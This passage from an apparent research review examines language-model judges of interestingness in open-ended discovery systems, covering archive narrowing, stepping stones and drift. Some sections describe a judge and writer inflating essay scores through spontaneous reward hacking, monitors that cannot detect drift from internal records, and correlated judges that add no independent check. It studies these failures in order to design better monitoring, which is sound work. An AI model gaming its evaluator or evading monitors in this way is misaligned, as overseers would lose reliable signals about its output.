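The paper gives only one system prompt and describes no model run without it. The personality traits came before this prompt, and the request for novelty came after it. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary from the company where some of the researchers work, describes the system as having no target image and no explicit definition of progress. The first claim is accurate, since the prompt names no particular object, but the second is hard to reconcile with the instruction to make things that look familiar.

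The model was asked for familiar objects, which weakens the comparison with people. If it chose a recognisable car seat where a person might have chosen a strange blob, it was following instructions. The instructions also affect semantic recall, which gives higher scores for much the same thing the model was asked for. People still scored slightly higher on that measure, though nobody had asked them for familiar objects.

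The prompt is less likely to explain the repetition. An agent could follow the instruction by making a different familiar object each time, and there are thousands to choose from. Different models also got stuck on different things. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that scored worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to produce mushrooms, while two smaller Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba filled their archives with noise. The instruction alone also can't explain the differences between memory lengths, because it was there in every case. It might still have made the repetition worse, since refining a form that already works is one way to produce something recognisable.

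The obvious experiment is to repeat the default runs without that sentence, or with an instruction to choose whatever seems interesting. Until someone does this, the replication shows that a model can narrow an archive while making its images more recognisable, but not how much of the pull toward familiar things comes from the model.

### Selecting virtual creatures

The second experiment comes closer to a direct comparison, because people and a model were given the same choices. In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) evolved simulated soft robots built from small blocks that were rigid, soft, or able to expand and contract. A small version of Google's Gemma 3 saw two robots at a time, each as a row of four snapshots, and chose the one that moved more "adorably". In other runs the word was "weirdly", "solemnly", "dynamically"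 or "motionlessly". The model judged each pair again with the positions swapped, and its choice counted only if it picked the same robot both times.

Each population had 30 creatures and evolved for 50 generations. Miyazaki and colleagues measured variety by counting the positions where two creatures' genetic codes differ and averaging over all pairs. The average ended at 33.9 under random selection, but fell below 20 for every word when the model selected.

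Any consistent preference should speed up convergence in a small population with no reward for variety. People's choices had the same effect. Nine students each took a population through 20 generations, three for each of "adorably", "weirdly" and "solemnly". By generation 20, their populations had converged about as much as the model's had, although they seemed to converge more slowly for "adorably" and "weirdly".

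Miyazaki and colleagues could compare the students' and the model's first round of choices directly because both started with the same pairs of creatures. The students and the model agreed on 43.3% of pairs for "adorably", 62.2% for "weirdly" and 55.6% for "solemnly". Across all three words, they agreed on 145 of 270 choices, or 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

Despite this, the evolved creatures had much in common. "Weirdly" led to bodies that opened or spread wide under both kinds of selection, and "solemnly" led to squarish bodies that hardly moved. But the model's solemn creatures were often hollow, while people preferred dense ones. For "adorably", people looked for faces and small animals, while the model most often named fluidity.

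A weak shared preference could explain how such different choices led to similar results. Over the 600 selections in twenty generations, random disagreements would largely cancel out, while the shared preference and any consistent bias would accumulate.

The similarity may also be weaker than it sounds. Miyazaki and colleagues judged it partly by eye, from three populations per word. They also mapped the creatures using written descriptions generated by Gemma, so the map may reflect the features that Gemma tends to mention. Similar outcomes were not rare, since "solemnly" and "motionlessly" also produced much the same shapes. With nine participants and one small model, the study is best read as a first indication that a model and people can agree on single choices without agreeing on overall direction, or the reverse.

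### One item and the whole archive

Picbreeder showed the opposite mismatch, with good individual images in a poor archive. Earle and colleagues also calculated semantic fidelity, which measures how closely each image resembles its best-matching noun, averaged over the archive. The model with no memory had the highest semantic fidelity but the lowest semantic coverage of any setting. A system can raise its average fidelity by publishing the same clear image repeatedly, so someone tracking only that average would have thought the worst archives were improving. Adding personalities lowered the average because it reduced the repetition.

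The model's own ratings failed in a similar way. The companion page shows the top-rated images from a run with ten steps of memory. All of them are soda-can lids, with titles such as "Pop Top" and "Photorealistic Can Top", and each has an average rating of 5.00. A single lid may well deserve a high rating, since it is hard to evolve anything so realistic from these networks. The mistake is giving another lid the top rating when the archive is already full of them.

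A model of interestingness is supposed to avoid this by taking account of what already exists. Each rater in this experiment saw some of it, in a sample that included the archive's top-rated pictures. Late in the run, that sample must have included many lids. The paper doesn't print the rating instructions, so the raters may never have been asked to mark images down for repetition. Either way, showing the raters part of the archive wasn't enough to make their scores reflect the whole archive.

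One person might not have done much better than the model, either. Each student narrowed a population about as far as Gemma did, and Earle and colleagues mention a prolific Picbreeder user who fixated on minimal shapes and straight lines. The original site stayed varied with over a thousand people choosing, and giving the model 1,000 artificial personalities moved its coverage toward the human level. Part of the gap between people and the model may therefore come from comparing many people's tastes with a single model's. To test this, researchers would have to compare a model's archive with archives that individual people built alone.

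## Can a judge recognise a stepping stone before it leads anywhere?

The judges described so far mostly score how interesting an item is now. An archive also needs items that make later discoveries possible, including dull ones, and nobody can observe that value when an item first appears. Fascinating items can also lead nowhere, so whether scores can safely decide what the archive keeps depends on how well present interest predicts later usefulness.

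### A sense of potential

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed models of interestingness, are optimistic. They write that people can "sense potential even when we don't precisely know where it leads", as when children pick up skills through play without meaning to, or scientists explore a new area before anyone knows what it is good for. A model trained on human writing may have absorbed some of this sense.

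One difficulty is that much of the writing about a discovery comes after it has succeeded. People then describe its origins as promising, and they seldom write about hunches that came to nothing. A model may therefore have learned what promising ideas look like in retrospect.

A more basic objection is that the stepping-stone argument applies to any score assigned in advance. Lehman and Stanley made it against scoring by distance from a goal, but a judge that rejects the crescent as a dull picture does as much damage as one that rejects it for not resembling a skull. An advance score can still help, though. Picbreeder's visitors kept the crescent because they liked it, and top-rated images there had more top-rated children than other images did. A score for interest also has no fixed target, so it can't mislead a search in quite the way that goal distance does. Experiments are needed to find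 out how well it predicts which images will be stepping stones.

### Theorems and definitions

The answer may depend on the kind of item. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) studied Mathlib, a large library of mathematics whose proofs a computer can check. Its contributors list the main theorems and definitions of each file, and Gangloff tested what predicts their choices. The predictors included a rating from a language model, Qwen2.5-32B; a combination of features available as soon as an item exists, such as the length of its statement; and a measure of how much later work used the item.

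The table gives the probability that each predictor ranks a listed item above an unlisted one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Main theorems | Main definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Features available at once | 0.783 | 0.609 |
| Later use | 0.581 | 0.677 |
| Language model's rating | 0.759 | 0.549 |

Adding later use to the early features did not improve predictions for theorems. For definitions, later use was the best predictor, and the language model did little better than chance. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for their content and definitions for what they make possible.

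A definition is much like a stepping stone, because its purpose is to make later theorems possible. The experiment predicts what contributors chose to list, which differs somewhat from how fruitful a definition proved to be. But in a separate test on Mathlib's history, a definition's form did not predict its later use either. Gangloff suggests that an exploring system could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use.

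Predicting what other people will build on is harder, even for theorems. Gangloff took 4,244 papers in which later authors had cited some results by number but not others. The language model ranked a cited result above an uncited one from the same paper 59.1% of the time.

### HindSight: matching ideas to later papers

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether researchers go on to pursue the research ideas that a judge rates highly. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote 200 ideas on ten topics in AI. For half of them, it started from a paper published before June 2023 and retrieved related work from the same period, while for the other half it had only the name of the topic.

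Jiang then collected 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. Jiang compared ideas and papers by their embeddings, and an idea matched a paper if the paper was among its 20 nearest and had a similarity of at least 0.96. This threshold is less strict than it sounds, because the similarities mostly fell between 0.91 and 0.98. Each paper p received an impact score:

h(p) = 0.6 · c(p) + 0.4 · v(p)

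Here c(p) is the paper's citation count, rescaled from 0 to 1, and v(p) is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea's HindSight score is the highest h(p) among its matches, or 0 if it has none.

A different model, Qwen3-32B, rated the ideas from 1 to 10. Its average ratings for overall quality were almost the same for the two groups, at 7.44 for the ideas based on papers and 7.40 for the others. The two groups' HindSight scores differed widely, at 0.297 and 0.119 respectively.

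Among the ideas based on papers, the judge's novelty ratings had a correlation of −0.29 with the HindSight scores, so the ideas it rated more novel tended to score lower. The relationship was modest, accounting for about 8% of the variation in rank. For the ideas written from a topic name alone, the correlation was −0.14, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 100 ideas. An idea for making image generators more efficient got a below-median rating of 7.33 but resembled a later paper with 53 citations. A broad proposal to apply game theory to groups of AI agents got 8.0 and matched no later paper.

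Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be right, but the method probably produces part of the correlation, because an idea unlike the existing literature is also likely to be unlike the next 30 months of papers. Jiang acknowledges that rewarding resemblance to published work can undervalue ideas that open entirely new directions, and that a score of zero may only mean nobody has pursued the idea yet. Both caveats are important for stepping stones, which may take much longer than 30 months to lead anywhere.

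Another problem is that Llama's training data run to December 2023, so they could include half a year of the papers that Llama was supposed to anticipate. Jiang mistakenly treats the six months after June as a safety margin. The judge, released in 2025, had probably been trained on more of these papers. It would rate an idea as less novel if researchers had since carried it out, and this alone could produce a negative correlation.

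A typical "impact" score also shows only that a similar paper got into a leading conference, not that later work built on it. The median idea based on papers scored 0.403, and almost all of that must come from the 0.4 given for a leading conference. The experiment gives some reason to distrust a judge's novelty scores as forecasts of what a field will take up next, but little evidence about whether the judge can recognise a stepping stone.

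### Judges that already know the outcome

Hindsight affects many tests of this kind. The discovery that a bacterium plays a role in stomach ulcers at first met with disbelief. A current model would probably rate the idea highly, but its training data covers what followed. *SciImpact* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the influence of research, has the same weakness, and the paper acknowledges that some of its cases may be easy because famous work is already prominent in the models' training data.

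Researchers can prevent a model from relying on memory by testing it on papers published after its training ended. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of papers from the same field and period and asked which had more citations. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave it again with the order reversed. On 904 pairs from 2025, Qwen3-30B was correct 71.7% of the time, rising to 83.1% after training on citation data from earlier papers. Training also improved accuracy on papers that appeared after the original models' release, which the models can't simply have remembered.

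This is the best evidence for the optimists, but it concerns early popularity. The 2025 papers had little time to gather citations, and Tong and colleagues note that some papers attract few citations at first and become highly influential later. They also paired papers whose citation counts clearly differed, which makes the task easier than sorting an archive of similar items.

Scores for originality and significance may do worse. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) finds that, for submissions in finance and accounting, a model's correctness score predicted publication but its originality and significance scores did not. The same was true of GPT-5's scores. This is discouraging because a stepping stone is more likely to stand out for its originality than for its correctness.

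Current models can at least recognise that a question is new. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) describes a test on 40 questions from conference papers that appeared after the models' training. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly 90 percentage points less often. A judge may therefore need to be asked directly whether a question is new. Even then, a correct answer shows only that nobody has studied the subject, not that anything will come of it.

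Hindsight may matter less in some tests than in others. *PreScience* (2026) compares how well models forecast the contributions of papers from the month before their training cutoff and the month after. The scores hardly changed. GPT-5.2's fell from 5.71 to 5.60, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 4.90 to 5.06. But the papers from the month before the cutoff had not yet become famous, so this comparison can't show how much a model gains from knowing which papers became famous.

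### Surprise marks breakthroughs and failures

A different test is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) used five open models to compute the perplexity of over two million abstracts from papers published after the models' training cutoffs. With Llama 3 8B, ordinary research articles had an average perplexity of 9.15. Papers linked to *Nature*'s 2024 list of ten people who shaped science averaged 12.25, but the average for 327 retracted articles was nearly as high, at 12.09.

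In the natural and social sciences, papers with high perplexity were more likely to appear in both the most and the least prestigious journals. Those in leading journals tended to receive fewer early citations. A judge that penalises unpredictable text will lose some of the breakthroughs, while one that rewards it will let in more of the failures. Perplexity measures unpredictability rather than interest, so a judge that reads for content might separate the two groups better, but Zhang and Evans did not test this.

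### Waiting fifty years

Some important papers go almost uncited for decades. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) finds that many such papers became highly influential more than 50 years after publication, and that the models of citation growth then available could not predict this delayed rise. A test on papers from 2024 or 2025 can't cover these cases, because decades of citations to those papers don't exist yet.

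A model trained only on old text could be used to test whether a judge can recognise a stepping stone before it leads anywhere. One such model is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Someone could show it papers from the 1920s, ask which seem promising, and compare its choices with the papers later scientists built on. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

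Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 would not be enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports a similar problem, and finds that only training on text from the period guarantees that a model is free of later ideas.

Old text can also contain later knowledge, for instance in a modern editor's preface. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) therefore tests TypewriterLM, a model with a cutoff of 1913, on 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after 1913 suggests that later knowledge leaked into the training data.

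Historical models are also much weaker than current ones, so if one failed to pick out the important papers, the cause could be its lack of ability rather than the unpredictability of science. *SciTBERT* (2026) presents a more modern family of scientific models, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2025. They don't answer questions in words, but researchers could train a classifier on top of the 2013 model and check its choices against what happened over the next dozen years.

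### Credit from descendants

Instead of predicting an item's value, a system can wait and measure it. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, do this for coding agents that improve themselves by rewriting their own code. An earlier system of this kind, which *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes, keeps an archive of all the agents it discovers and favours those with high benchmark scores as parents. The newer system scores an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

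CMP(a) = passed tests in the clade of a / all tests taken in the clade of a

Suppose an agent passes 4 of 10 tests, and its two children pass 9 of 15 and 7 of 10. Its clade has passed 20 of 35, so it scores 0.57, although its own result is 0.40. Another agent passes 6 of 10, but its only child passes 3 of 15, so it scores 0.36. The new system would tend to branch from the first agent, whereas a system that used only the agents' own results would tend to branch from the second.

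SICA is another self-improving system that relies on an agent's own performance. To see which score is the better guide, Wang and colleagues correlated each system's scores with the best result an agent's descendants eventually achieved, giving more weight to agents whose scores were based on more test results.

| System | 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA, own performance | 0.44 | 0.27 |
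| Darwin Gödel Machine, own performance | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, clade | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own score thus carries only a little information about its descendants. Without the weighting, the clade's lead on the SWE-bench tasks shrinks to 0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41. The clade score also has an advantage because it includes results from descendants. Wang and colleagues left out the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant, so that the score would not include the result it was meant to predict. The best agent from the new system solved 34 of the 60 tasks, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 for SICA.

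Descendant credit comes late. A new agent's clade contains only the agent itself, so the formula returns the agent's own test score, the same weak guide as before. The Huxley-Gödel Machine partly compensates by adding some randomness to its choice of parents, which gives agents with few results a chance to produce descendants. But an item never receives this credit if nobody builds on it or a filter removes it on the first day.

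Open-ended systems also lack a benchmark to show which descendants succeeded. Researchers could instead score an ancestor by counting the descendants that people or a judge find interesting, but a biased judge would then bias the ancestor's score.

### Twenty stones in a row

Even a fairly accurate filter can easily block a discovery that requires many steps. Suppose a discovery needs 20 stepping stones in sequence, and the filter wrongly rejects each with probability 0.1. If the errors are independent, the filter keeps all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. For an even chance of keeping them all, the error rate would have to be about 0.034.

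Discoveries often have more than one possible route. With ten routes of 20 stones each and independent errors, the probability that at least one survives is:

1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 0.73

However, a judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it undervalues a certain kind of item, it will probably do so on every route. Suppose ten of the 20 stones on each route are of kinds that all the routes need, and the judge gives the same verdict on a kind wherever it appears. The probability that at least one route survives then falls to about 0.34. If all 20 are of shared kinds, the extra routes add nothing and the probability is 0.12 again.

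These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often a judge wrongly rejects stepping stones. The true rate for odd-looking items could well be higher than 0.1, and at 0.2 a single route would survive only about 1% of the time. But a system may produce a similar item again later. If each stepping stone gets a second, independent chance, the error rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01 and the route survives about 82% of the time. The second chance helps much less if the same judge repeats its mistake.

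A lenient filter is less likely to reject stepping stones. OMNI-EPIC's judge rejected one task in 23 in the short run with training. If stepping stones were no more likely to be rejected than other tasks, all 20 in a chain would pass with probability 0.41. But a filter that rejects so few tasks also does little to keep out dull ones.

### Discard or postpone

A system can also keep the items it judges dull and choose them less often. OMNI multiplies their sampling weight by 0.001, while OMNI-EPIC discards them. If the system misjudges a stepping stone, reducing its weight delays the discovery it leads to but doesn't rule it out.

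The length of the delay depends on the weight given to a misjudged stone. Suppose that, at every step of a search, the system can choose the next stone on a route or any of 100 other items with full weight. It chooses one item at a time, with probability proportional to weight, and choosing the stone once is enough to reach the next one. With 20 stones and an error rate of 0.1, the judge will misjudge two on average. The table shows the expected number of choices when it misjudges exactly two.

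| Treatment of items judged dull | Wait for one misjudged stone | Wait for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 101 | 2,020 |
| Weight × 0.1 | 1,001 | 3,820 |
| Weight × 0.001 | 100,001 | 201,820 |
| Discard | never | never |

With a multiplier of 0.1, two mistakes make the search take almost twice as long. With OMNI's multiplier, they make it take about a hundred times as long, which in practice may be little better than discarding the stepping stones. OMNI's regular relabelling shortens the search only if the model changes its answer.

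The milder weight leads the system to choose dull items more often. If an archive holds 100 interesting items and 900 dull ones, a multiplier of 0.1 sends about 47% of the choices to the dull items, while a multiplier of 0.001 sends them less than 1%. The right setting depends on how often the judge is wrong about stepping stones, which nobody has measured.

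## Which kinds of drift would the scores miss?

When a judge filters an archive, a monitor can track only the items the judge lets through. Even without a filter, a judge's average score would reveal some kinds of drift and miss others. The table gives inferences about how the average would respond to each kind, not measured results.

| Change | Likely effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Output repeats trivial variants | Falls if the judge sees enough of the archive, otherwise steady |
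| Output is new but irrelevant | Falls, or stays steady if the judge compares items only with their neighbours |
| Output only gets harder | Steady or rising |
| The judge can't understand the output | Usually falls, whether the output is worthless or just unfamiliar |
| People's interests change | None |
| The judge changes | Jumps, although the output is the same |
| Output moves toward the judge's taste | Rises |

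### Trivial, irrelevant or merely harder

Repetition is the easiest kind of drift to detect, provided the judge can see what came before. OMNI's model could mark "collect 7 wood" as boring because its prompt listed what the agent already did well. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), which compares ways of evaluating text generators, points out that neither models nor people can penalise a loss of variety when they score samples one at a time. Scores based on perplexity even tended to improve as the samples became more repetitive.

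A separate measure of variety helps, but it can also fail. One text source in the same benchmark used its vocabulary more evenly than any other, even though its samples completely repeated one another. Another source repeated blocks of text within each sample, so neither the evenness measure nor a check for overlap between samples detected the repetition.

A judge can miss irrelevant work if it compares each new item with similar earlier ones. Suppose a mathematics system gradually moves into a branch that almost nobody cares about. A judge asked whether each theorem would interest mathematicians in general might give lower and lower scores. OMNI-EPIC's judge instead compares a new item with the ten most similar ones in the archive, which helps it catch repetition. Once the archive held enough theorems from the obscure branch, all ten would come from that branch, and a new theorem could pass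 just by differing from them, even if it interested almost nobody.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, describe a similar problem they call frame lock-in, in which a system is stable, varied and reports its results honestly but works on a question that is no longer worth answering. They argue that other failures, such as a shrinking range of tasks, show up in quantities the system already tracks, but that detecting frame lock-in requires a perspective outside the system's own criteria. They cite scattered evidence. In one case, agents that could read records of earlier failures made faster progress, but the records could also keep them from trying a different approach.

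The average interest score may rise when a system's work gets harder but not more interesting, because most models' ratings of interest closely follow their ratings of difficulty. OMNI-EPIC's prompt makes this worse by accepting any task that isn't too easy for the robot.

### Work the judge can't understand

A judge often gives a low score to an item it can't follow, but the score doesn't show whether the item is worthless or just unfamiliar to the judge. Suppose half of the items a judge can't follow are worthless and half are valuable, and it gives low scores to 90% of the worthless ones and 80% of the valuable ones. A low score then raises the probability that such an item is worthless from 50% to only about 53%. If the average score fell for this reason, people would know the output had become strange to the judge, but they would have learned almost nothing about its value.

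The opposite error is also possible. A judge more capable than human readers may keep giving high scores to work that it understands and they don't. The average score would not fall, even though the output had drifted beyond what people could understand.

Faldor and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that OMNI-EPIC's generator and judge "could generalize well outside the distribution of human data" as the archive of discoveries they can draw on grows, but they offer this as a hypothesis and leave it to future research. In support, they say they searched online for the environments OMNI-EPIC had generated and didn't find the same ones. But that is evidence only about the generator's output, and an environment can be absent from the internet and still consist of familiar parts, such as balls, ramps and moving platforms.

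To test the hypothesis, researchers would need items well outside what people have written about, and people willing to study them long enough to form an opinion. The closest evidence is discouraging, because models predicted people's interest much less accurately for model-written maths problems than for human-written ones. But the model-written problems were still ordinary competition maths, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a model would judge something completely unfamiliar.

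### When people change, or the judge does

A judge with fixed weights and a fixed prompt can't adjust to changes in what interests people. If people tired of a certain kind of puzzle, the judge would keep scoring new puzzles of that kind as before, and the average score would stay level while the output became less interesting to them.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that a monitor that reads only a system's internal record can't distinguish a run that has drifted from its goal from one that hasn't if both runs leave the same record. The monitor receives the same input both times, so it must give the same answer and will be wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Li and colleagues compare this to checking a paper's bibliography, where a real reference and an invented one can look equally complete and only a search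 of the literature can tell them apart.

They define drift as departure from a goal that some person or institution has authorised. An open-ended system has no such goal, but the reasoning still applies if people's current interests take its place. An archive of puzzles could be identical in a year when people love puzzles and a year when they are sick of them. However, the result rules out only a monitor that is always right. People's interests often change slowly, so a monitor that assumed they had stayed the same might be right most of the time.

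A change in the judge, such as a new prompt or an updated model, can move the scores even if the system's output stays the same. This could cause a false alarm or, if the judge became more lenient, hide a real decline. Re-scoring a fixed set of items can reveal such a change.

### When the judge is also the filter

Scores are most misleading when they decide what survives and also serve as the drift signal. In the OMNI paper, Zhang and colleagues warn about this by quoting Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They apply it to their own proposal as well as to formulas for novelty. They write that if someone trained a task generator to produce tasks that the model of interestingness rated highly, the model might stop being a good indicator of what is interesting.

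Selection can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose an archive holds two kinds of item in equal shares. The judge passes items of the first kind with probability 0.9 and items of the second kind with probability 0.5. After each round, the system copies the surviving mix to refill the archive. After n rounds, the second kind's share is:

0.5ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 0.5ⁿ)

| Round | Share of the second kind | Mean pass probability |
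|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.90 |

The judge's pass rate rises from 70% to 88% in five rounds, even though no item has improved and the archive has lost nearly all of one kind. The increase in each round equals the variance of the pass probabilities divided by their mean, so the pass rate rises fastest while the archive is still varied and levels off when only one kind is left. On a chart, the system would appear to have improved and then stabilized.

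Whether people lose anything depends on how their interests relate to the judge's. If people rate the first kind 50 and the second kind 70, their average rating falls from 60 to 51 over the same five rounds. In general, the change in people's average rating in each round is:

Cov(pass probability, people's rating) / mean pass probability

When the judge tends to pass what people like, the covariance is positive and the archive improves for people too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) gives a similar condition for models that repeatedly train on a selection of their own output. The reward to users rises if it correlates positively with the score used for selection, and otherwise may oscillate or move away from its maximum. A filter that agrees only moderately with people can therefore make the archive much better for them.

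The agreement may not last, though, because the covariance depends on what the archive still contains. A judge may first remove the obviously dull items, which it recognises easily. The judge and people may then disagree about the differences that remain.

The example probably exaggerates how quickly a real archive would narrow, because OMNI-EPIC screens each task only once and keeps everything that passes. Suppose that in each round the generator proposes as many new items as the archive already holds, with the same mix of kinds, and the judge screens only the new ones. After five rounds, the archive would be about sixteen times its original size, and the second kind would still make up 23% of it. The generator could also invent a third kind.

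The example also assumes that the pass probabilities never change. A good model of interestingness should pass a kind of item less often as it becomes more common, and the mix would then settle where both kinds passed equally often. But a judge can fail to do this, as one vision-language model did when it gave top ratings to an archive full of soda-can lids.

An archive can lose variety by chance, even if the judge has no preference. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses text that models repeatedly learn from and rewrite. If a form has frequency p and a new batch contains M independent samples, the probability that the form is missing from the batch is (1 − p)ᴹ. A kind of item that made up 1% of an archive would have about a 37% chance of being missing from a random batch of 100. Riis uses "drift" as geneticists do, to mean this random loss rather than movement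 away from people's interests. Random loss would cause no steady trend in the average score, because chance removes high-scoring and low-scoring kinds alike.

Riis also shows in a mathematical model that selecting for quality, correctness or novelty can preserve structure that plain copying would lose. But he notes that a filter that keeps only finished results can erase the failed attempts and intermediate steps that later learners need to search for themselves. His theory covers simple models that predict each word from the previous few, so it may not carry over fully to modern language models.

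### Experiments with repeated selection and revision

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a version of the two-kind result for generative models. In each round, a model produces several samples, a judge with a fixed reward r(x) tends to choose the one with the highest reward, and the next model trains on the chosen samples. As the number of samples per choice grows, the share of each item x approaches:

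pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^{r(x)} / E[e^{r(x)}]

The two-kind example follows the same formula, with the pass probability in place of e^{r(x)}. Ferbach and colleagues prove that when the models train only on chosen samples, the average of e^{r(x)} rises toward its maximum and its variance shrinks to zero.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as planes. In each round, their image model generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. The judge was an image classifier, and the reward was its confidence in the most likely class for each picture. This reward doesn't explicitly favour any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. The average reward rose steadily, as the theory predicts, while the shares of the ten classes became increasingly uneven.

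In another version, the model trained on a mixture that gave real photographs two-thirds of the weight. The class shares then stayed roughly even, and the reward still rose before levelling off. In the two-kind example, adding the original mix in the same proportion would hold the second kind at about 43%. An open-ended system can't use this remedy directly, because a fixed collection of old items would keep pulling it back to where it started.

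The experiment supports the prediction that a judge's scores can improve as variety falls. But its scores measured a classifier's confidence, which is very different from a language model's opinion of what is interesting. Each new model also trained only on the latest selection, with no archive of earlier items. The main charts show single runs, although three repeated runs gave similar results.

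Language models can produce a similar gap by revising a single item. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which one copy of a model scored a college application essay and gave advice, and another copy rewrote the essay. The two copies did this five times for each of 23 essays. Human annotators scored the essays on the same criteria, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

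With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores started close to people's but then rose much higher, while people's scores fell in the last round. In people's scores, only grammar and punctuation kept improving, while depth, detail and style levelled off or got worse. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the gap was smaller and people's scores rose in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and the writer made the same mistakes because they were the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because a third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier exchanges, gave scores close to people's. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the judge and the writer saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Shared history therefore seems to matter at least as much as shared weights. The models date from 2023. The experiment also had no archive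 and no selection among competing items, so it shows how a judge's scores can diverge from people's during revision, but not how an archive narrows.

Revision can also pull different items toward the same subject. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports on 40 research ideas, ten from each of four methods, that an automated system refined and tested in experiments. Some ideas that began on other subjects moved toward interpretability, the study of how models work internally, as the system refined them, but ideas from the paper's own method, which looks for unusual directions, did not. If a judge favored the same subject, its scores would rise as the ideas became more alike.

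### Why a second judge may not help

An obvious safeguard is to have one model filter the archive and another monitor it. In the two-kind example, the result depends entirely on how the second model's preferences differ from the first's.

| Second judge's pass probabilities (first kind, second kind) | Mean at the start | Mean after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference: 0.9, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
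| No preference: 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Opposite preference: 0.5, 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Only the judge with the opposite preference would flag a problem. Someone would still have to check whether the archive had become worse or the second judge's preferences were merely unusual.

The same problem affects verdicts on single items. If each of two judges is wrong with probability e and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong about the same item is:

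e² + ρ · e(1 − e)

If two judges are each wrong on 20% of items, they are both wrong on 4% of items when their errors are independent, 12% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 20% when their errors are identical. In the last case, the second judge adds nothing.

Chen and colleagues note that a generator and its evaluator have correlated biases when they share weights. Using a different company's model as the evaluator should reduce this correlation, but perhaps not by much. *The One-Word Census* (2026) finds that 105 language models largely share the same default one-word answers. When models do depart from the most common answer, they tend to give the second most common one. Sharing default answers is different from sharing judgments, but it makes independent errors less likely. Some current systems lack even this protection. In *EvoGens* (2026), for example, language models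 both write and score research ideas, and the paper acknowledges that no human experts evaluated the results.

Software developers have a better independent check. In the coding experiment in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), the search selects programs by a score that combines a model's verdict with the results of visible tests. Separate hidden tests, which the search can't influence, measure whether the programs work. Chen and colleagues also describe an automated system for training a language model whose internal score reached record highs without any improvement on an outside measure. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign.

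No hidden test can establish whether something is interesting, so the outside measure has to come from people. Zhang and colleagues propose, as future work, collecting human ratings of the model's judgments and using them to retrain it as often as necessary. The ratings would have to include items that the model rejected. After ten rounds of the two-kind example, a person who looked at 100 random items from the archive would have about a 76% chance of seeing none of the second kind, and in that case their ratings could not show that the model was wrong to reject such items.

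## How could the scores raise an alarm without deciding what survives?

Operators can also use a judge's scores only as a warning, without letting them change the archive. The monitor below combines methods researchers developed to check chatbots and other language-model products. Nobody seems to have tested the combination on judgments of interest, so the worked numbers illustrate how the monitor would operate but don't measure how well it would perform.

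### A monitor, step by step

1. Before the run, the operators fix the judge's version and prompt. They also set aside an anchor set, a fixed group of items with human ratings that the judge will score repeatedly.
2. At regular intervals, a program draws a random sample of everything the system has proposed since the last check, including anything a filter rejected.
3. The judge scores how much each sampled item would interest people. The program stores the scores outside the archive.
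4. The program sorts the items into niches, such as puzzles, races and building tasks.
5. People rate a random subsample from each niche without seeing the judge's scores.
6. The program uses these ratings to correct the judge's average for each niche, then compares the result with a baseline, the average human rating from an early part of the run.
7. If a niche falls clearly below its baseline, the program alerts the operators, who ask people to look at the niche. The program deletes nothing and doesn't change how often the system builds on any item.

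The baseline is a level of interest, so the monitor doesn't penalise distance from the starting point. Picbreeder could have moved from crescents to skulls without setting off an alarm, provided people found the skulls as interesting as the crescents.

The scores stay outside the archive because a generator that sees its scores, as The AI Scientist's can, could begin to write for them.

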